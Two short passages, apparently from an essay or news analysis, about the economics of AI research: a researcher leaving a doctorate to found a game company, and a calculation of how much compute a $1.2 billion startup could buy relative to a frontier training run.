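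Dean, LeCun, Li and Sutskever could raise money on their reputations, which few researchers can do. Louis Castricato had less to rely on. O'Brien reports that after more than seven years of studying language models, Castricato decided that fundamental research on them was over and that "now it's just applications". He quit a doctorate at Brown University and founded Overworld, a small company that builds interactive game worlds. A postdoctoral researcher who needs three more papers to get a permanent job faces a different choice, and the 2022 survey suggests that such a researcher would probably overestimate how much reviewers like scale.

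If Discovery Loop spent all of its $1.2 billion renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per GPU-hour, leaving nothing for salaries or failed experiments, it would get about 600 million hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 8.5 × 10^26 operations in that time, slightly fewer than the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra once. A new company can afford to develop a method and measure how it scales, but if the method needs as much compute as today's methods, its founders will soon have to raise far more money or take the idea back to one of the companies they left.
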